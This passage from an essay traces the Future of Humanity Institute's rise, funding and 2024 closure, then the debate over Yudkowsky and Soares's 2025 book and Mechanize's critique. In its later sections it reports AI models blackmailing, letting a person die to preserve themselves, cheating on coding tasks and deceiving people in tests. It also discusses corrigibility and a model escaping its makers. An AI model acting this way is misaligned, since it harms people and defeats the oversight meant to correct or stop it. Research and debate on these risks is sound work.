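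Oxford may have reached some of them earlier by other means. According to Sandberg, Russell gave the keynote at a conference that FHI hosted in September 2013, and people at FHI's first AI conference, in January 2011, saw an early manuscript of the book. Gates fits the essay better, since his best-known remarks on the danger date from January 2015. But he had presumably read the book before he praised it, so he could consider Bostrom's arguments as well as his title.

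The essay is more convincing about people who had never considered the arguments. They could dismiss Yudkowsky from a one-line biography, but not Bostrom.

AI researchers who disagreed with Bostrom now had a reason to say why. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to fellows of AAAI, the society that had commissioned the 2009 panel, and asked when they thought anyone would achieve it. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not share Bostrom's concern. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who joined FHI the following year, answered that someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years can still worry about it now.

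Russell and Dafoe had the stronger argument, because Etzioni had asked only about timing. A fellow who answered "more than 25 years" might accept all five steps of SI's argument, or none beyond the first. Other critics wrote opinion pieces about the limits of existing AI, which also missed the point, since Bostrom had allowed that superintelligence might be decades away. Still, these critics were arguing with Bostrom, whereas the AAAI panel had discussed the same fears seven years earlier without naming SI or FHI.

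But his post did not make researchers agree with him. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's members responded by regularly taking part in AI conferences and publishing there. FHI would not have needed to do this if Oxford's name had been enough to convince practitioners.

### Money and posts

FHI grew quickly after the book. Private individuals had given it £760,000 in total before 2016. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded FHI's researchers $1.8 million from a donation by Musk. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its first years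 and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

MIRI gained too, but much less. The Future of Life Institute gave it $250,000 in the same 2015 round, about a seventh of what FHI's researchers received. By the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $4.25 million in general support for MIRI and £14.9 million (very roughly $20 million) for FHI. These two funders, which cared about AI risk and knew both institutes, each gave FHI several times as much as MIRI.

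This would fit with Oxford's name attracting support, but other explanations also fit. FHI had a wider range of work, and it spent its new money on a biosafety team and population ethics as well as AI. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had also found MIRI's mathematics itself unimpressive. The figures do show that respect for the subject did not automatically bring respect for the charity that had promoted it first.

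The book probably brought MIRI money indirectly. Its reception helped to change Karnofsky's mind about the problem, and he then looked for people who were working on it. The organisation he led became one of MIRI's main funders.

The two institutes also kept working together. In 2015 Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote a paper with Armstrong of FHI for a workshop at the AAAI conference. It was on "corrigibility", the problem of building an AI that does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Ough writes that Yudkowsky's earlier co-authorship with Bostrom "symbolised the entrance of his unorthodox ideas" into academia. "Symbolised" is the right word, since Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* had come out years before and MIRI stayed outside the universities. The new academic posts were at FHI and at centres in Cambridge that FHI's people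 helped to set up.

FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Sandberg explains that the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring. Being at Oxford probably helped FHI attract this record sum, but it also kept FHI from spending much of it.

### Oxford closes the institute

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from raising funds and hiring staff. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's staff had a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

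Some of the complaints were more serious. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the course of Covid-19 during the first wave, and a donor offered to pay to expand it. The project needed outside software engineers, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened. FHI also wanted to hire people from many disciplines quickly, and it had outgrown the faculty that was supposed to supervise it. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty's idea of hiring was to replace a teacher of ancient philosophy every 40 years.

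People who had worked at FHI also put some of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former academic manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty with the bill for a SIM card they had bought for a guest and failed to cancel. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg accepts part of this criticism, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how the rest of Oxford would take what it said.

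Scandals in 2022 and 2023 added to FHI's trouble. Some of its staff had spent part of 2022 in the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to fund work like theirs, and his business collapsed that autumn amid fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Bostrom says that when he asked whether the email had anything to do with FHI's closure, the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted him, and in its public statement it mentions only a regular review of how best to organise research.

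The dates support Bostrom on this point, since the freeze began about two years before the email came out. But the email could have made the faculty less willing to relent, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Oxford closed FHI without rejecting its ideas. The university recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected other Oxford researchers to continue the work. The Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford group that worked on large questions and had links to effective altruism, belonged to the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed. Ough describes it as less zany and more academically legible than FHI. Within four months of the closure, the university also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and, by Ough's account, much more deference to classical philosophy.

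There is little sign that FHI's closure harmed the arguments, which it should have done if people had believed them only because Oxford stood behind them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, FHI's largest team until it left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, became one of the leading institutions in its field. Dozens of former FHI staff work at the main AI companies, in think tanks and in government.

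FHI's staff discussed leaving the university, or moving to a college or to the physics faculty, but Ough reports that they still valued their association with Oxford and were reluctant to give it up. They may have been thinking mostly of careers and recruitment, where an Oxford post still helped whatever people thought of the arguments.

However, FHI's closure in 2024 is weak evidence about how much the Oxford name had mattered earlier, since the name could have been essential in 2010 and unnecessary by then. A researcher who joined an AI company in 2018 because of an Oxford fellowship could still have had the job when FHI closed, and *Superintelligence* was still an Oxford University Press book. Chatbots had also spread to hundreds of millions of users since late 2022, so people who had never heard of FHI were asking the questions it had studied.

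Not everyone thinks FHI deserved its standing. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality and perhaps harmful to understanding global risk. She objected to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, when the same institutions and incentives often produce them. Her objection applies to SI at least as much, since SI worked on almost nothing but AI. But Seth Baum, who works at another institute on catastrophic risk, thought Bostrom and FHI had backed up their public prominence with serious research, unlike some famous authors who write about the collapse of societies.

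### A bestseller without Oxford

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Neither has a university post, and their trade publisher, Little, Brown, doesn't rely on academic referees. The book made the *New York Times* bestseller list. Its endorsers included the economist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

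Well-known names therefore helped this book too, although they came from outside Oxford. Bernanke's Nobel Prize is not evidence of what a machine would do with power over people. Critics who object to borrowed credibility in Bostrom's case have more reason to object here, since Bostrom had at least written papers on the subject.

Press reviews were mixed. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found the argument clear but its conclusions hard to accept, *New Scientist*'s thought the argument fatally flawed, and the *New York Times*'s compared the book to a Scientology manual. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book in much more detail in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and admit at the start that their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that AI safety has no standard argument for critics to answer,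 but that Yudkowsky is its central figure and his book comes closest to a canonical case. They don't mention Bostrom or Oxford.

They also don't fault Yudkowsky for lacking a degree, but complain that he and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The book's main claim is that the methods companies use to train AI will produce systems with preferences alien to ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream, and they think nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power.

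Barnett and his colleagues reply that evolution had far less control over its result than gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's models. Evolution can shape the brain only through the genome, which has about three billion base pairs, or six billion bits. The brain has about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses on Bostrom's 1998 figures, so the genome has roughly one bit for every 80,000 synapses. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a model directly, and they think it has more in common with a child's upbringing. Someone raised entirely among people who think it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

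This is a good objection to the analogy, but it doesn't refute the claim. Controlling every connection helps only with behaviour that training can measure. Suppose two sets of connections give the same polite answers to every question in training and differ only in what the system would do if it could copy itself out of the company's reach. Training can't favour the safe one. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they write that a model's friendly talk is little evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it to talk that way.

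Barnett and his colleagues answer that the same reasoning would imply that any colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is a poisoner. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. How reassuring that is depends on how well a system's behavior when it is weak predicts its behavior when it is strong. Their observation dates from November 2025 and can't settle what more capable systems will do.

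Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from real systems in the book's online appendix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had invented, and another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and his colleagues call all of this rare and distinctly human, so they count it as evidence against "alien drives". A commenter on a reader's repost of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because people's preferences conflict too. SI's fourth step is that most goals conflict with human values, and for that claim blackmail is a worrying sign whether or not a human would do it.

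The rest of the dispute is over speed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will get only one try, because a system strong enough to kill everyone can't serve as a test. Barnett and his colleagues expect many intermediate stages in which people can spot problems and correct them. They compare AIs at these stages to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but too weak to take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about nearly the same thing in 2008, and neither FHI's work nor its closure had brought the two sides closer.

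Barnett and his colleagues conclude that the method is closer to theology than to science, since no observation of present systems could refute it. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares merely by calling them religious leaders. Their harsh verdict follows several thousand words on the argument itself. Before 2014, few people in the AI industry had thought Yudkowsky, SI's founder, merited such a detailed response.

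### Who gives the warnings now

The best-known warnings about AI now come from people who build it or whose research made it possible. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement cites nobody's arguments. Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely, said the progress of AI itself had changed his mind. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he no longer did.

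Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took part in Karnofsky's 2011 call with Tallinn and suggested at the time that there might be no bomb to defuse. In a January 2026 essay he described the danger as serious, but he rejected the claim that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. He relied on experiments in which his own company's models had deceived and blackmailed people. The appendix to the MIRI book includes the same kind of evidence, so even SI's founder now cites how current systems behave alongside the theory.

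This supports the view that recognition would have come without Oxford. Leading scientists seem to have changed their minds when machines began to do alarming or impressive things, and a philosopher's title played no visible part. The warnings are also only a partial endorsement of SI, because someone can fear extinction from AI and still doubt that one system will improve itself overnight. Baum told Ough that AI seemed to be developing into many systems rather than the single all-conquering machine that turns the world into paperclips in Bostrom's example, though he said this might change.

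This evidence is limited because AI improved a great deal after 2012, when a neural network cut the error rate in a leading image recognition contest from about 26% to about 15%. Interest in what happens if machines surpass us would have grown after that whether or not FHI existed. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, so its success and the later warnings may be due in large part to the same progress in AI.

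The other reason is that the people who now cite the behaviour of AI systems often already knew the arguments, sometimes through Oxford. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, when his company was new. Altman read *Superintelligence* years before he signed the 2023 statement. Jan Leike worked at FHI before he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. When a model in a test uses blackmail to avoid being replaced, a researcher who knows Bostrom's 2012 paper will recognise self-preservation as an aim that serves almost any goal, while someone who had never met the idea might record the blackmail as an odd mistake.

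Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have developed AI governance, but would have recognized the threat later and had fewer trained people. He also raises the possibility that Bostrom's vivid description of advanced AI made executives such as Altman more aware of its power, in which case Bostrom's book may have helped speed up the technology it warned about. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to say whether FHI had been a success.
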